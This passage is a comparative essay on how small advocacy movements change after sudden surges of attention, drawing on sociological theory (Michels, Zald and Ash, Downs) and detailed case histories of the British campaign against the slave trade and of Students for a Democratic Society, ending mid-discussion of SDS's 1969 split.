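# What happens to small advocacy movements when they suddenly gain mass attention

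## What a sudden surge of attention is and how the cases were chosen

Most advocacy groups stay small, but a few grow many times over within weeks or months, usually after an event puts their cause in the news. New people then join faster than existing members can meet them. They bring labour, money and publicity, along with their own ideas about what the group should demand, how far it should go to get it, and who should be in charge. Sociologists have studied how growth changes political organizations since before the First World War, though mostly in ones that grew over decades.

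Six cases of much faster growth have left enough of a record to compare. The earliest is the British campaign against the slave trade, from 1787 to 1807. The next two, both American, are Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a left-wing student organization of the 1960s, and the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign of the 1980s, which called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The Pirate Parties of Sweden and Germany, which grew out of disputes over copyright and file sharing, stood for election. Extinction Rebellion has organized mass civil disobedience over climate change in Britain since 2018. The most recent case is a set of groups that have campaigned since 2023 for limits on the development of advanced AI, which they regard as a danger to humanity.

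### Organizations, triggers and surges

*Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, by the sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1977), distinguishes a movement from the organizations that campaign for it. It defines a movement as a set of opinions and beliefs in a population that favour some change in society. A movement organization is a formal body (in plain terms, a named group with members or supporters) that identifies its goals with those preferences and tries to achieve them. By these definitions, the American civil rights movement was the large part of the population that wanted justice for black Americans, and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People was one of several organizations inside it.

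A surge is a jump in members, sign-ups, donations or press coverage that happens within days or months and is large compared with the group's earlier size. Two thousand new supporters would be a surge for a group of two hundred, but not for a group of a million. The trigger event is whatever sets off the surge, such as a verdict, a mass arrest, a march or a resignation.

In the spring of 1977, for example, 1,414 activists from the Clamshell Alliance occupied the site of a nuclear power plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and spent the next twelve days in jail. According to Moyer (1987), in *The Movement Action Plan*, the press turned its attention to the prisoners, who were held in armories around the state, support demonstrations sprang up across the country, and over the next months activists started hundreds of new local anti-nuclear groups. The Alliance was the organization, the occupation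 and the jailings were the trigger, and the new groups were the surge. Moyer was an activist writing for other activists, and his "hundreds" is a round figure. Even so, the example shows that much of a surge can happen outside the organization that set it off.

Moyer's own use of "trigger event" is a little narrower. In the passage in Commons Library's *Bill Moyer's Movement Action Plan and Four Roles of Activism*, it means a "highly publicized, shocking incident" followed by a campaign of rallies and civil disobedience. The wider sense is more useful for comparing cases, because a well-attended march can start a surge without shocking anybody. In either sense, people identify the trigger afterwards, because most arrests and marches don't set off anything.

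### What can change, and how to observe it

Organizational capacity is the people, money, systems and decision rules a group has for absorbing newcomers and acting on its plans. The simplest measure is the number of supporters per organizer. A group with five organizers and 500 supporters has one organizer for every 100 people. If 10,000 more sign up in a month, it has one for every 2,100, and someone who writes in offering to help may wait weeks for a reply. The length of that wait is a second measure, where records exist. A third is how much money came in and whether the group turned it into staff and systems before interest passed. McCarthy and Zald distinguish the cadre, who take part in decisions, from full-time staff who do not and from "workers" who give time now and then. Counting organizers therefore takes some care, because a surge can multiply the workers without enlarging the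 cadre.

Message drift is a change in what a group demands or stands for that its founders did not decide on. Identifying it involves comparing the founding demand with later manifestos, resolutions and slogans, and then establishing who made the change. The second step is harder and more important, because founders sometimes choose to widen the demand themselves, which does not count as drift. Drift is not always a failure, since it can happen democratically, as when newcomers outvote the founders at a properly run conference.

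Radicalization is a move towards more sweeping aims or more disruptive tactics, with violence only as its extreme form. Aims and tactics need separate tracking: a group can call for the end of capitalism in a lawful pamphlet, or block a motorway to demand better home insulation. It also helps to know where in a movement the change occurs. The radical flank, meaning the part of a movement whose tactics or aims are more extreme than those of its mainstream, can grow while the mainstream stays put. (Whether a radical flank helps or harms the moderates is a separate matter, on which researchers have run experiments.)

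Retention is the share of newcomers who are still members, or still active, after a stated time, and a year is a convenient one. It is hard to decide whom to count as a newcomer. McCarthy and Zald avoided the word "member" because it implies very different levels of involvement in different organizations. They instead distinguished adherents, who believe in the movement's goals, from constituents, who give an organization time or money. A surge counted in email addresses consists largely of adherents, and a low retention rate among them may mean only that few ever became constituents. This is one reason studies of retention are hard to compare. A group can also grow despite low retention. If the imaginary group above keeps a tenth of its 10,000 newcomers, it loses 9,000 people but is still three times its old size.

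### Political and partisan

Campaigners often say they do not want their issue "politicized". They usually fear partisan sorting, in which supporters and opponents of a cause come to line up by party. Politicization itself means that politicians and parties openly contest an issue, and a campaign for legislation can hardly avoid some of that.

A group may lobby, testify, organize voters and provoke angry debates while its supporters and opponents remain spread across the parties. The signs that a contested issue has also sorted by party are a widening gap between the parties' voters in opinion polls, party-line votes in the legislature, and rallies where all the politicians on stage belong to the same party. The Pirates fit awkwardly here because they founded their own parties, which made them partisan without joining either of the established camps.

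### Why growth might change a group

The oldest account of how growth changes a political organization is named after two sociologists, Max Weber and Robert Michels. Weber described how a charismatic leader's following gradually becomes an organization with offices, rules and salaries. Michels studied Europe's socialist parties and trade unions and asked why a small number of officials ran them all, even though they were formally democratic.

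In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties*, Michels argues that large organizations must delegate because a thousand members can meet to discuss their affairs only with great difficulty, and ten thousand cannot do it at all. At first the members control the delegate closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, the chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and could not open negotiations with employers without a written authority signed by every member. But as the work grows more complicated and requires skill, the organization trains and pays specialists. The members see summary reports, and their control over the leaders becomes "fictitious". Michels's conclusion, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", became famous. He thought that leaders' power rose in direct proportion to the extent of the organization.

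On the Weber-Michels view, a growing group should also become more cautious and put its own survival first. Officials who earn their living from the organization have a reason to keep it safe, and a group with a treasury, a press and a payroll has more to lose from a confrontation than a dozen friends do. McCarthy and Zald similarly assumed in their own theory that movement organizations behave "as though organizational survival were the primary goal".

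It is unclear how well this carries over to a surge. Michels's organizations had years to absorb their recruits. In the German Socialist Party, he reports, comrades often regarded a man who had carried his card for eight or ten years as a "young" member, and newcomers with new ideas went through a long "quarantine" before anyone listened to them. Some German socialists defended a strong central executive because growth would otherwise give influence to new and "theoretically untrustworthy" people. A group that grows twentyfold in a month has no such quarantine and may have no officials. Michels's mechanism might still operate later, or the newcomers might take over before it starts.

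The best-known reply to Weber and Michels is a 1966 article by Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash (later Garner). It grew out of an exam answer Ash wrote for Zald's 1963 seminar (Garner and Zald, 2012, *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*). Zald and Ash accepted that organizations often grow cautious and oligarchic but denied that they must. Depending on conditions, a movement organization could vanish, decline, grow, split, merge with another, become more radical or become more democratic internally.

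Three of the conditions Zald and Ash named bear on surges: incentives, membership rules, and leaders and factions. Some people stay for the cause, some for the company and some for pay or other material benefits, and a group that offers only the cause is more vulnerable when hopes for it fade. Inclusive organizations ask little of their members and let them belong to other groups, while exclusive ones demand time, discipline and often a probationary period. Zald and Ash expected inclusive groups to fade faster and exclusive groups to be more likely to split and to take up new goals. Michels assumed that leaders free of their members' control would become more moderate, but Zald and Ash observed that such leaders make the organization more radical if they are more radical than its members. A core that settles down can also drive its most impatient members into a splinter group.

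These propositions are more realistic than a single law, but harder to refute, because almost any outcome fits one of them. They can be tested only if researchers establish a group's incentives, rules and factions using evidence from before the outcome.

A third account concerns the public more than the organization. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to domestic problems moves through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

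1. A bad condition exists, and experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public is not.
2. Dramatic events bring alarm, together with enthusiasm about solving the problem quickly.
3. People realize that a solution would cost a great deal, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people grow discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue is usually arriving at stage two.
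5. The issue passes into a "twilight realm" of lesser attention with occasional revivals.

Downs thought only some problems went through this cycle. He wrote that the likely ones hurt a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and do not stay exciting. The slave trade, as seen from Britain, fits the first two criteria well. Nuclear war fits the first badly because it would have killed Americans of every kind.

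Downs's cycle was an observer's impression when he published it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorting them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Activity then fell, but in the five areas where Peters and Hogwood made the comparison, it averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak than before. Downs had expected this, since the agencies and programmes that a burst of interest creates tend to outlive it. The test is indirect, because it counts changes to government organizations rather than measuring public attention. For defence and foreign affairs, which peaked in the 1940s, the period before the peak also covers less than seven years of the 1930s, while the period after it includes much of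 the Cold War.

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs left it unclear whether governments act before or after the public sees the costs. This matters to campaigners because a short surge may leave a lasting institution behind if governments act before, but very little if they act after.

Different evidence bears on each of the three accounts. A group that becomes more radical as it grows is evidence against Weber and Michels, at least in the short run. A group that keeps its newcomers after press coverage fades shows that an organization can partly escape the cycle Downs described. In both cases, what the group asked of people when they joined would matter to Zald and Ash's account.

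### How the cases were chosen, and their limits

Each of the six movements started small, grew suddenly and left a record of what happened next. The AI safety groups' record is the weakest of the six because it covers about three years and is still incomplete.

All six are also cases that people have heard of. The sociologist McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, calls this problem "selection on the dependent variable": scholars study the movements that happened and so exaggerate how often movements happen. He and Hilary Boudet instead studied 20 American communities facing proposals for energy projects with serious environmental risks, and found one opposition movement. It was short-lived and tame, and accounted for 24 of the 28 protests across the 20 communities. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for the jobs.

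So a campaigner cannot learn from six famous surges how likely a surge is, or which events will trigger one. McAdam considers studies of existing movements "perfectly appropriate" for questions about their internal dynamics, the main questions here. That is probably a bit generous, because fame also distorts the picture of what happens inside a movement. Groups that tore themselves apart attract historians and memoirs, so the record may leave out groups that quietly trained their newcomers and carried on.

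The cases also cover a narrow political range. Most of the six lean left and none belongs to the right, so the set does not include the Tea Party or any campaign against abortion. McCarthy and Zald admitted to the same bias in their own material. This bias weakens any general claim about how movements behave, especially claims about partisan sorting, which would ideally draw on causes that sorted in each direction.

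Finally, no case has a control group, such as an identical Freeze campaign that never drew crowds. Wars, elections and police action were changing these groups at the same time as the newcomers were, so some of what looks like the effect of a surge would have happened anyway. Timing offers a partial check, because newcomers can't have started a shift in demands that began before the surge. Newcomers also very likely caused any change they pushed through over the founders' objections.

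## The British campaign against the slave trade, 1787 to 1807

In 1787 British ships were carrying about 50,000 Africans a year to Caribbean colonies where half a million people lived in slavery, according to Walvin and Radburn in *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*. On 22 May that year, twelve men met in London, voted that the trade was "both unjust and impolitic", and formed a committee to collect and publish evidence against it. Nine of them were Quakers, members of a small Protestant denomination that had long opposed slavery. Thomas Clarkson, who had written a university essay on the subject, was the committee's investigator and travelling organizer. William Wilberforce, who took up the cause at the request of his friend William Pitt, the prime minister, was its spokesman in Parliament.

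### Why the committee attacked the trade and not slavery

Ten of the twelve were present on 7 June 1787. Clarkson recalled in *The History of the Rise, Progress, and Accomplishment of the Abolition* that a discussion "unexpectedly arose" that day about exactly what they wanted. They decided that emancipation, the freeing of people already enslaved, was not one of their aims.

The campaigners expected that ending the trade would indirectly help people already enslaved. If planters could no longer buy new captives, Clarkson reasoned, they would have to treat the workers they had well enough for births to replace deaths. He tried the argument on a clergyman in Monmouth, who asked whether freeing the slaves would cause confusion in the islands and where the planters would find labourers. Clarkson could answer that nobody was proposing to free them, and that a growing population would supply the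 labour. The demand to end the trade also didn't challenge the planters' legal ownership of the people they already held.

The expectation turned out to be wrong. According to the preface to the 1839 edition of Clarkson's book, all the leading abolitionists except a Mr Stephen, who had lived in the islands, "suffered a great disappointment". Agents ran many plantations for absent owners and had little reason to spare the workers, and indebted planters drove their workers hard whenever the price of sugar rose.

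### The first surge, 1787 to 1788

Each committee member sent a dozen copies of an announcement to friends around the country, and by mid-July the committee had a list of 130 "country correspondents". *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998), a doctoral thesis that draws on the committee's minute books, shows that this list depended heavily on the Quakers, who had about 50,000 members and 150 correspondents of their own. Clarkson put the Quaker share at nine-tenths. The committee could therefore use a national organization before it had many supporters.

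The trigger event was a public meeting in Manchester in December 1787. Campaigners there, several of them also political reformers, drew up a petition to Parliament. They spent almost £130 on newspaper advertisements across Britain and Ireland to publicize their resolutions and appeal to other towns to follow their example. They spent about £50 more on letters to mayors. Their petition gathered 10,639 signatures, more than a fifth of the town's population, according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*. In 1788 the House of Commons received over a hundred petitions for abolition from 93 towns, boroughs and counties.

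Historians disagree about whether London or Manchester led the campaign. Seymour Drescher credited Manchester with turning a low-key London lobby into a popular movement, while John Oldfield thought London controlled the timing. Jones's view is closer to Drescher's. The London committee had mentioned petitions in its first circular and knew about the Manchester meeting in advance, but it called for petitions only after Manchester had done so.

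The London abolition committee expanded quickly once letters started arriving. It grew to thirty members, set up a sub-committee to answer urgent mail between meetings, and copied the Manchester abolitionists' use of provincial newspapers. In its first year it printed 76,758 copies of its pamphlets and reports.

The campaign's message became unclear almost at once. Petitioners in Wakefield wanted regulation first and abolition "in due time", the City of London asked only for an inquiry, and a Sheffield newspaper presented that town's petition as a step towards emancipation. This may have been the start of message drift, though the committee had added to the confusion in January 1788 by printing a tract on freeing slaves. It then began rejecting manuscripts that went beyond its aims. In August it reported that it had needed to disclaim emancipation "by publick advertisement", and it published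 a similar correction in 1792.

In February 1788, when MPs had received only fourteen of the petitions, the government defused the pressure by ordering an inquiry by the Privy Council, a body of royal advisers. The abolition committee immediately stopped encouraging public activity and began looking for witnesses. Dismayed delegates from Manchester came to London, but Wilberforce believed that the facts would be enough to pass a bill. He later warned the committee that "unnecessary" local associations might offend Parliament. His caution resembles what Weber and Michels expected of growing organizations, except that he was concerned with votes and had no salary to protect. Parliament passed a law that year limiting how many captives a ship could carry, but the committee did not endorse it because regulating the trade implied that it was acceptable.

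For the next three years local supporters had no petitions to organise, but they found former slave-ship surgeons willing to testify and copied out ships' crew lists. The Plymouth committee commissioned an engraving of a packed slave ship, which the London committee redrew as the famous plan of the *Brookes*. In April 1791 the Commons still rejected abolition, by 163 votes to 88.

### The sugar boycott and the petitions of 1792

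The defeat led to a much larger surge, part of which began outside the committee. William Fox, a Baptist and former bookseller, published a pamphlet urging people to give up West Indian sugar and rum, since Parliament was "not only unwilling but perhaps unable" to act. He told readers that anyone who ate a pound of sugar consumed two ounces of human flesh. By the end of 1791, the printer had produced 70,000 copies. Clarkson estimated in January 1792 that 25,000 families had joined the boycott, and later that as many as 300,000 people had. Nobody kept a national register, so these figures are guesses by an enthusiastic supporter who had travelled widely. Even a small boy in a Shropshire family refused to have his shoes blacked because he had heard there was sugar in the polish.

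Women could not sign the petitions, but they did much of the household buying and led the sugar boycott. Artisans and servants joined too. The committee did not formally endorse the boycott in 1791 or 1792. Clarkson asked each correspondent to distribute a thousand copies of Fox's pamphlet, but he wrote as a private individual. The committee ordered 5,000 copies of a summary of evidence that included extracts from Fox. This allowed the committee to gain supporters from the boycott without taking responsibility for it. The boycott failed as economic pressure because too few people kept it up for long enough. Jones argues that its real effect was recruitment, since many boycotters went on to form committees and organize petitions.

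The committee was meanwhile preparing a petition drive in secret, so that planters and merchants would have no time to organize against it. Clarkson toured England and William Dickson, another agent, toured Scotland. Their contacts handed out evidence without telling people that a petition would follow. By the end of the session Parliament had received 519 petitions. The National Library of Scotland counts 185 of these as Scottish, though Scotland had sent few in 1788. The number of petitions that a town's ordinary inhabitants could sign rose from about 50 to nearly 430.

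The usual figure of 390,000 signatures is less certain. Drescher extrapolated it from newspaper reports of 44 petitions, and it implies an average of about 750 names per petition. Jones suspects that this is a little high, because newspapers tended to report petitions from big towns. Glasgow's had more than 13,000 names, but the county petition for Shropshire had 464 and the one from Bridgnorth about 150. He still thinks the figure is only slightly exaggerated, given that a campaign in 1814 collected 750,000 signatures.

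Most petition signers never dealt with the London committee. Local correspondents collected the names, and about a third of those who wrote to the committee about petitions in 1792 were Quakers. Signing also gave people no vote on the committee's demands. This is probably the main reason such a large influx put so little strain on a committee of about thirty.

### Delay, revolution and war

On 2 April 1792 Wilberforce again proposed to abolish the trade. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, amended the motion to make abolition gradual, which won over the waverers, and the Commons passed it. The committee met the same afternoon and resolved to oppose anything short of immediate abolition. Some of its supporters were satisfied, however, and a Birmingham artisan gave Wilberforce a carved medallion to celebrate. Later that month the Commons set 1796 as the end date. The House of Lords then insisted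 on hearing its own evidence, and in June it put off the remaining evidence until the next session. In August 1793 the committee complained that the Lords had heard only five days of evidence. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls Dundas a "great delayer", but historians still dispute his role.

Events in France and its colonies made the delay much more damaging. Many abolitionists had welcomed the French Revolution of 1789. The Manchester committee congratulated the French on "universal Liberty", and in February 1792 Clarkson was asking his contacts for money to support France's new National Assembly. In August 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, the French sugar colony that is now Haiti, had revolted, and defenders of the trade used the revolt to discredit the committee. The committee replied that only abolition would prevent a similar revolt in the British islands. The revolt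 alone did not defeat the campaign, since the great petition drive came after the news had reached Britain.

The campaign collapsed in 1793. France executed its king in January and was at war with Britain by February. Popular campaigning now looked disloyal, and opponents could brand abolitionists as Jacobins, after the radical faction of the French Revolution. That summer the committee recommended the sugar boycott in its own name, dropped the idea within weeks, and closed its annual report by trusting to "the blessing of Providence". The historian Robin Blackburn, in Workers' Liberty's *Robin Blackburn on the dynamics of anti-slavery* (2017), describes the result in Parliament as "a complete blockage". The trade continued past the 1796 deadline.

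The committee could not have prevented the war, but the charge of Jacobinism had some basis. In Manchester the same men led both the abolition committee and the society for political reform. Mass petitions and consumer boycotts also looked like the popular politics that ministers feared. A purely parliamentary lobby would have been harder to smear, but without the petitions it might well have failed to win even the 1792 resolution for gradual abolition.

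### The quiet revival and the Acts of 1806 and 1807

The committee met in May 1804 for the first time in seven years. When a new bill came before the Commons in 1805, the planters' lobby dismissed abolitionism as "a remnant of Jacobinism", and MPs postponed the bill. The committee planned a public meeting and cancelled it within a fortnight. From then on the committee campaigned quietly. Quakers gave out thousands of pamphlets, and in 1806 it asked selected supporters to write to their MPs separately, so that each letter would look spontaneous.

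Clarkson toured the country again in 1805 and reported that the old supporters were as keen as ever, but that people between eighteen and twenty-five knew very little about the slave trade. This is some evidence that the core supporters stayed committed for many years, but nobody recorded how many of the people who signed petitions in 1792 still cared.

In Parliament the abolitionists narrowed their aim further. Wilberforce persuaded Pitt to restrict the supply of slaves to foreign colonies by royal order in 1805, and the Foreign Slave Trade Act of 1806 built on that. By Jones's account, the restriction made about two-thirds of the trade illegal. The bill attracted so little notice that it passed its last Commons vote by 35 to 13, and the planters' lobby grasped its importance too late. Lord Grenville, prime minister since Pitt's death, then introduced total abolition as a government measure,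 and it became law on 25 March 1807. Both Whigs and Tories claimed the credit at the election that spring, so the cause, though contested, did not divide along party lines.

How much the public contributed in these last years is unclear. UK Parliament's *Key dates* records a Manchester petition for the 1806 bill with more than 2,000 names, perhaps a fifth of the number who signed there in 1788. Drescher argued that abolition became a real issue in the 1806 election and even helped William Roscoe win in the slaving port of Liverpool. Jones replies that Roscoe had kept his views quiet, and that a mob of sailors attacked his carriage when he came home after voting for abolition. This evidence suggests that the committee gained more by hinting at public support than by displaying it.

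### Did the narrow demand hold the coalition together, and did it win?

The campaign's supporters included Quakers, Anglican evangelicals, radicals and town corporations. Hercules Ross, who owned an estate in Jamaica, publicly supported ending the trade, but he seems very unlikely to have supported emancipation. So the narrow demand probably widened the coalition. Even so, some supporters were content with gradual abolition, and many dropped away in 1793 though the demand had not changed. On Jones's evidence, the people who stayed belonged to networks of faith, family and business that existed before the campaign and lasted through its inactive periods.

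*Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) recommends that campaigners against animal farming pursue major legislation that would significantly curtail the industry but that the public would accept more easily than ending it entirely. Its example is the campaign against the slave trade. However, the committee made the same demand in 1788, 1792 and 1807, and the results were an inquiry, a resolution for gradual abolition and a law. Because the demand stayed the same, it cannot explain why the outcome changed, although it may have been a condition of success. There was also no parallel campaign for emancipation in 1787 to compare it with.

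Historians disagree about whether public pressure caused abolition. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery had helped Britain to industrialize but no longer suited its economy. Shillington (2019), in *The Debate*, summarizes his view as holding that politicians accepted the philanthropists' demands for economic reasons. Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, answered that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807, and that public mobilization forced the country to act against its own interests. The New York Review of Books sets out his evidence that the slave system was still expanding, but points out that neither he nor his allies explained why so many people at the time thought the West Indies were in decline. This is a serious gap, because MPs who believed in the decline could have supported abolition for economic reasons even if they were mistaken.

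Other explanations fit the timing better. Petley finds that the revolution in Haiti, the naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 and better abolitionist arguments had undermined the claim that British sea power needed the trade. Walvin stresses a long shift in public feeling against cruelty, while Radburn points to religious revival, a wish for national renewal after the loss of America, and growing trade with India. Gelien Matthews, writing alongside them, emphasizes revolts by the enslaved, but she discusses revolts from 1816 to 1832, which relate to the end of slavery itself. UK Parliament's *Wilberforce makes the case* treats abolition as mainly a parliamentary campaign, which describes 1806 better than 1792. The most defensible reading is that mass petitioning put abolition on Parliament's agenda, and that war, a change of government and careful lobbying got it passed.

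Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, one of the AI safety groups that have campaigned since 2023, finds this history encouraging. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he says the abolitionists succeeded "very quickly, in changing the minds of the public", although the trade was embedded in the economy and costly to end. The article objects that banning the trade took two decades and ending slavery about three more, which is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. Both are right, since public opinion changed much faster than the law. Five years after its first meeting, the committee had several hundred thousand signatures, a limit on how many captives a ship could carry, and a Commons resolution that never took effect.

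## Students for a Democratic Society, 1965 to 1969

Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) was far more open than the abolition committee, which gave people who signed a petition against the slave trade in 1792 no vote on its demands. By 1967, anyone who attended a meeting of SDS's National Council could vote there. Two years later, SDS had split into factions, one of which later planted bombs.

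SDS began as the student department of the League for Industrial Democracy, an older socialist educational body. In June 1962 SDS members met at Port Huron, Michigan, and adopted the Port Huron Statement, which Tom Hayden had mostly written. It called for "participatory democracy", meaning that people should share in the decisions that shape their lives. SDS had 2,500 members in December 1964, of whom 1,365 had paid national dues, according to Sale's *SDS* (1973), a history based on interviews and the group's archives.

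The leaders of SDS were friends, and Robert Ross, one of the founders, recalls that the group grew slowly, through personal contact and working papers. Myers (1989) reprinted Ross's essay with others by SDS insiders in *Toward a History of the New Left*, and noted that most such accounts come from the founding generation or its sympathizers. The newcomers' perspective is therefore less well documented.

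### The march and the denunciations

In December 1964 the National Council, made up of chapter delegates and elected national members, considered holding a march in Washington against the Vietnam War. It voted the idea down, reconsidered, and narrowly passed it. According to Ross, the most influential opponents were founders who had left college to organize poor city neighbourhoods and thought a national march would take effort away from that work.

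SDS had little reason to expect a surge. The *fall 1963 spring 1964* chapter of Sale's book records protests over Vietnam that drew 50 students in Detroit and 35 at Howard University. In February 1965 the United States began bombing North Vietnam heavily, and the *spring 1965* chapter describes how requests for information then swamped the national office, which had almost nothing to send except a hurried fact sheet and a few copies of an old paper. Todd Gitlin, a former SDS president, hoped 5,000 people would march on 17 April. Between 15,000 and 25,000 came, and Sale calls it the largest peace march in American history.

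Sale gives these figures for the surge:

| Date | Members claimed | National members | Chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1964 | 2,500 | 1,365 | 41 |
| June 1965 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 80 |
| October 1965 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 89 |
| October 1966 | 25,000 | 6,000 | 265 |
| June 1967 | 30,000 | 6,371 | 247 |
| April 1968 | 35,000 | not given | 280 |
| November 1968 | 80,000 to 100,000 | not given | 350 to 400 |

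The first column is mostly guesswork. Students could join a campus chapter without joining the national organization, the chapters kept haphazard records, and the national office kept no count of local members. From October 1965 to June 1967, the claimed membership tripled, while the national membership grew by about 60 per cent. The November 1968 figure is the least reliable because applications were arriving so fast that the staff member responsible for them said "we just stopped counting", according to Sale's *fall 1968* chapter. Sale gives a range of 30,000 to 100,000 for June 1969, so nobody can say whether SDS was growing or shrinking when it split.

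The march nearly doubled the number of chapters by June, but the larger jump in members came in October, after prominent people denounced SDS. The columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak accused it of having a "master plan" to sabotage the war effort by helping men avoid the draft. A senator called for the government to tear the antidraft movement up by the roots. Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach told reporters that his department had found possible Communists working for SDS. About a thousand people took out national memberships in the following days, and one student in Chicago said he wanted to be on the list if the government was going to red-bait SDS.

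SDS had no such plan. By Sale's account, the columnists had mixed together proposals that the National Council had already rejected. The only proposal still under consideration was a cautious programme of legal protest, which included encouraging men to register as conscientious objectors. Members rejected it that autumn by 279 votes to 243, with about a sixth of the ballots returned. Many of the October recruits had therefore probably joined because of a campaign that SDS never adopted.

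The episode also showed that the group's decision rules were poorly suited to sudden fame. Paul Booth, the national secretary, tried to calm the controversy at a press conference in Washington. He proposed that the government exempt young people from the draft if they served in schools, hospitals or poor neighbourhoods, and said SDS would encourage men to file as conscientious objectors in the meantime. Press coverage was fairly favourable, but many members thought the statement apologetic. Others objected that Booth had announced a policy while members were still voting on it, though waiting for the ballot would have left the accusations unanswered for weeks.

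### Gitlin's account of the press

*The whole world is watching* (Gitlin, 1980) is the best-known study of how press attention affected SDS. Gitlin, who was president of SDS in 1963–64 and later became a sociologist, examined coverage by the *New York Times* and CBS News, using their archives and interviews with activists and reporters. According to Commonweal's review, *The Whole World is Watching*, he chose these two because they had a reputation for sympathy. If even they distorted the movement, other outlets presumably did worse.

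Gitlin looked for "frames", the habits of selection and emphasis that make an event into a particular kind of story. Douglas's *In Praise of The Whole World Is Watching* summarizes Gitlin's analysis of how the *Times* covered the April march. The newspaper put the phrase "Holiday From Exams" in a headline, which made the marchers seem unserious. It noted that President Johnson was away at his ranch, which implied that they were wasting their time. The marchers outnumbered counterdemonstrators by at least 150 to one, but the newspaper printed a photograph cropped so that the two groups looked equal in size.

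As the movement grew, the coverage gave more space to violence, alleged Communists and marchers carrying the flag of the Viet Cong, the communist-led guerrillas in South Vietnam. *Protesting the Media* quotes Gitlin's explanation that "action was what was defined as news". As early as November 1965, march stewards from SANE, a moderate peace group, tried to surround a large Viet Cong flag with American ones so that the television cameras would miss it.

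Gitlin argued that this selective coverage changed SDS itself as well as its reputation. Reporters wanted individuals to quote and film, so they turned some leaders into celebrities, who then lost touch with the members. Revolutionary talk got more attention than patient organizing, which encouraged more such talk. Mark Rudd's career fits this account. He led the occupation of buildings at Columbia University in April 1968, one of the most dramatic protests of the year, and became national secretary of SDS in June 1969. Fame may have helped him win the post, though his role in shutting down a major university would have impressed many members anyway.

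The coverage also shaped who joined and what they expected. Ross writes that in 1965 "the mass media did S.D.S.'s recruiting for it". His clearest example is the phrase "participatory democracy", which the founders used to mean something close to extending industrial democracy to the rest of public life. Some journalists took it to mean that groups should decide everything by consensus. New members arrived believing this, and SDS meetings started to work that way. This was a fairly clear case of message drift, since nobody in SDS had decided on the new meaning.

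Gitlin was a participant with friends on the losing side of these changes, and two news organizations are a small sample. Walmsley (2015), a doctoral thesis based partly on the archives of *Newsweek* and the *Times*, warns against treating any publication as representative or journalists as faceless servants of an institution. The press was also selecting from real events, since demonstrators did carry the Viet Cong flags that television showed. Gitlin's evidence is strong on how the two outlets portrayed SDS, but it is harder to establish how much militancy the portrayal added.

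### Newcomers the founders never met

By the summer of 1965, many people at the SDS convention did not know one another. The *summer 1965* chapter describes younger, more alienated members who knew SDS mainly as the group that had called the march. Many came from the Midwest and Southwest, and their outlook became known as "prairie power". According to Myers, they had less interest in theory and little patience with coalitions or electoral politics. Jeff Shero, a Texan elected vice president at the convention, said his side was "by instinct much more radical".

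The founders had no good way to pass on their ideas. At an educational conference that December, Ross attended a workshop on ideology with about fifteen people, whose views ranged from free-market anarchism to technocratic planning. None of the others had read *America and the New Era*, the strategy document SDS had adopted only two years earlier. At the University of Chicago, where Ross was based, chapter meetings had grown from about two dozen people to about two hundred during preparations for the march.

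The national office could not help. In the autumn of 1965 it occupied about ten dingy rooms on the South Side of Chicago, where twelve to fifteen people worked for $12.50 a week and shared one apartment. Staff took weeks to answer requests for information and often left orders for literature unopened. SDS claimed 10,000 members, or roughly 700 to 800 for each worker. Clark Kissinger, Booth's predecessor, reported that members "find out what the organization is doing by reading the newspapers". This probably increased the press's influence inside SDS.

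The change of leadership was complete by the 1966 convention. Ross reports that all but one of the new National Council's elected members identified with prairie power, though he was the first alternate and had some reason to regret the result. The newcomers did not have to fight hard for control, because many founders had left the campuses and almost all of them believed in rotating offices and making way for new people.

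That belief came partly from Robert Michels. Richard Rothstein, another early leader, says that SDS in 1962 quoted Michels and the sociologist C. Wright Mills more than anyone else. Members took Michels's warning about oligarchy seriously and began removing the structures he said would produce it. They discouraged leaders from standing for re-election and let the executive committee decline from 1963. In 1967 they replaced the president and vice president with three secretaries, whose politics could be quite different. They also stopped asking for credentials at National Council meetings, where people who had just turned up soon outvoted the chapters' delegates.

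Rothstein thinks these reforms made SDS less democratic. Hayden, for example, stepped down as president after a year but remained influential, and members no longer had a formal way to hold him to account. Later leaders came and went too quickly to learn from their mistakes. Regional staff more or less appointed themselves, and some built up chapters that shared their politics. Small groups gained control of SDS partly because its offices were so weak, whereas Michels expected officials to entrench themselves through offices and expertise.

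### Progressive Labor and the split of 1969

The 1962 SDS constitution barred "advocates or apologists" of totalitarian principles from membership, which kept out Communists. In 1965 SDS dropped this clause and declared only that it opposed anti-democratic principles. Members found the worry about Communist infiltration old-fashioned, and their standing joke was "They can't take us over because they can't find us." Dropping the clause offended the League for Industrial Democracy, and in October the two organizations separated, officially over the limits that the League's tax exemption placed on political action.

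Progressive Labor (PL), a small Maoist party, could gain influence in SDS through meetings, without seizing the central apparatus that the joke assumed an infiltrator would need. Its antiwar offshoot, the May 2nd Movement, joined SDS, and its members brought an organized body of Marxist theory to a group that had largely stopped teaching its own. They argued that students should ally with industrial workers. A few dozen people with an agreed position have a large advantage in a meeting where everyone else has come as an individual, particularly if anyone present can vote.

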